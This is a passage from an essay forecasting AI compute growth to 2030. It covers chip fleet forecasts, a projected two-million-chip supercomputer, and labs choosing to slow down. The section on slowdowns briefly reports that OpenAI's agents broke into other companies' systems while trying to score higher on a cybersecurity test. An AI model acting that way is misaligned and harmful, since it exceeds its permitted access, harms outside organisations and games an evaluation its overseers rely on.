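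### What could happen by 2030

There are three main views of the next few years. The first is that the leading labs will keep growing nearly fourfold a year. Google has said its computing capacity must double every six months, which means quadrupling every year. If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadruple their fleets again in 2027, together they will have to add 22 to 34 million H100e. If the industry's spending grows by 60% and its chips become 30% more cost-effective, sales in 2027 will be about 69 million H100e, and the two labs would need between a third and a half of them. That is possible, but other customers would probably have to buy fewer chips than they plan to.

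The second is a slowdown around 2027 to 2029. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the labs will slow down, dominate the industry, or perhaps both. Spending plans also suggest a slowdown. If 69 million H100e are sold in 2027, the world's stock would grow about 2.3 times that year, and OpenAI's budget to 2030 implies that its capacity will grow about 2.1 times a year. Under IDC's forecast, sales would grow only about 1.7 times a year.

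The third is that AI raises economic output enough to pay for even faster growth. Epoch AI thinks sustained fourfold growth would need something like this once the headroom is gone. If AI produced trillions of dollars of extra output, investors would pay for more chips, and AI might also help design and build the factories. But factories take two to four years to build, so one started during a boom in 2027 wouldn't make chips before about 2029.

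I think growth in the requirement will most likely slow to a factor of between two and three a year in 2027. After that, the rate will depend mostly on AI revenue and new memory factories.

### A single system with two million chips

Some forecasters expect one training run to need millions of chips by 2030. The most detailed forecast is by Pilz and colleagues, who in April 2025 extended the trends in the largest AI supercomputers:

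| | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year | Leading system, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6× | 2 million |
| 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2×10^20 | 2.5× | 2×10^22 |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9× | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 megawatts | 2.0× | 9 gigawatts |

The system would be about as fast as 20 million H100s, because each of its two million chips would be about ten times as fast as an H100. In 90 days at 40% utilization, it could perform about 6×10^28 FLOP, or 120 times as much as Grok 4's training took. If training compute kept quadrupling every year, it would have grown about 1,000-fold by then, so even two million chips in one place wouldn't sustain that trend without much longer runs or lower precision.

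The forecast assumes that the trends of 2019 to 2025 continue, that companies can raise the money, and that they can supply nine gigawatts to a single site. Pilz and colleagues considered power the main obstacle and suggested spreading training over several locations. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost about $340 billion, including the buildings.

So far, growth has been slightly ahead of the forecast. On the forecast's trend, the largest system in August 2026 would have been equivalent to about 740,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 was equivalent to about 1.11 million. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the earlier study. OpenAI has also leased a site planned for ten gigawatts. But several companies share Colossus 2, and a large site isn't necessarily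 used for a single large training run.

### Why slower growth need not stop progress

If spending on chips stopped growing after 2026, the world would still add more computing capacity each year than the year before, because chips would keep getting better. If sales were 33 million H100e in 2026 and then grew only 30% a year, the stock would still rise from 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 to about 320 million at the end of 2030, before retirements. It would grow 1.8-fold in 2027, slowing to 1.4-fold in 2030.

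Labs can also get more from the chips they have. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. For these reasons, Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029, but it could still slow considerably. DeepSeek's models improved only about half as fast as the frontier in a year when its training compute barely grew.

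For a rival, slower growth would greatly reduce the number of chips it has to add each year. Suppose the leader and its rival both start 2027 with 6 million H100e, the middle of the forecast range for OpenAI:

| Leader's growth in 2027 | Capacity added, H100e | Equivalent in GB200s | Share of projected world sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 18 million | 7.1 million | 26% |
| 3× | 12 million | 4.7 million | 17% |
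| 2× | 6 million | 2.4 million | 9% |
| 1.5× | 3 million | 1.2 million | 4% |

Even 1.5-fold growth would mean adding 3 million H100e, more than twice what OpenAI added in 2025. A rival starting from a small fleet would gain less from the slowdown.

### When a lab chooses to slow down

Labs can also slow down by choice. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to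 projects that include alignment.

OpenAI had paused model training earlier in the year for a different reason. In July, its agents broke into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Delaying a run does little to reduce the number of chips a lab needs. Anthropic still has to pay for the capacity it has contracted, and it can use the chips for research or customers in the meantime. Even if training runs grow fourfold a year, the largest possible run grows by only about 17% during a six-week delay.

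Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, a lab will find it hard to slow down alone for long.
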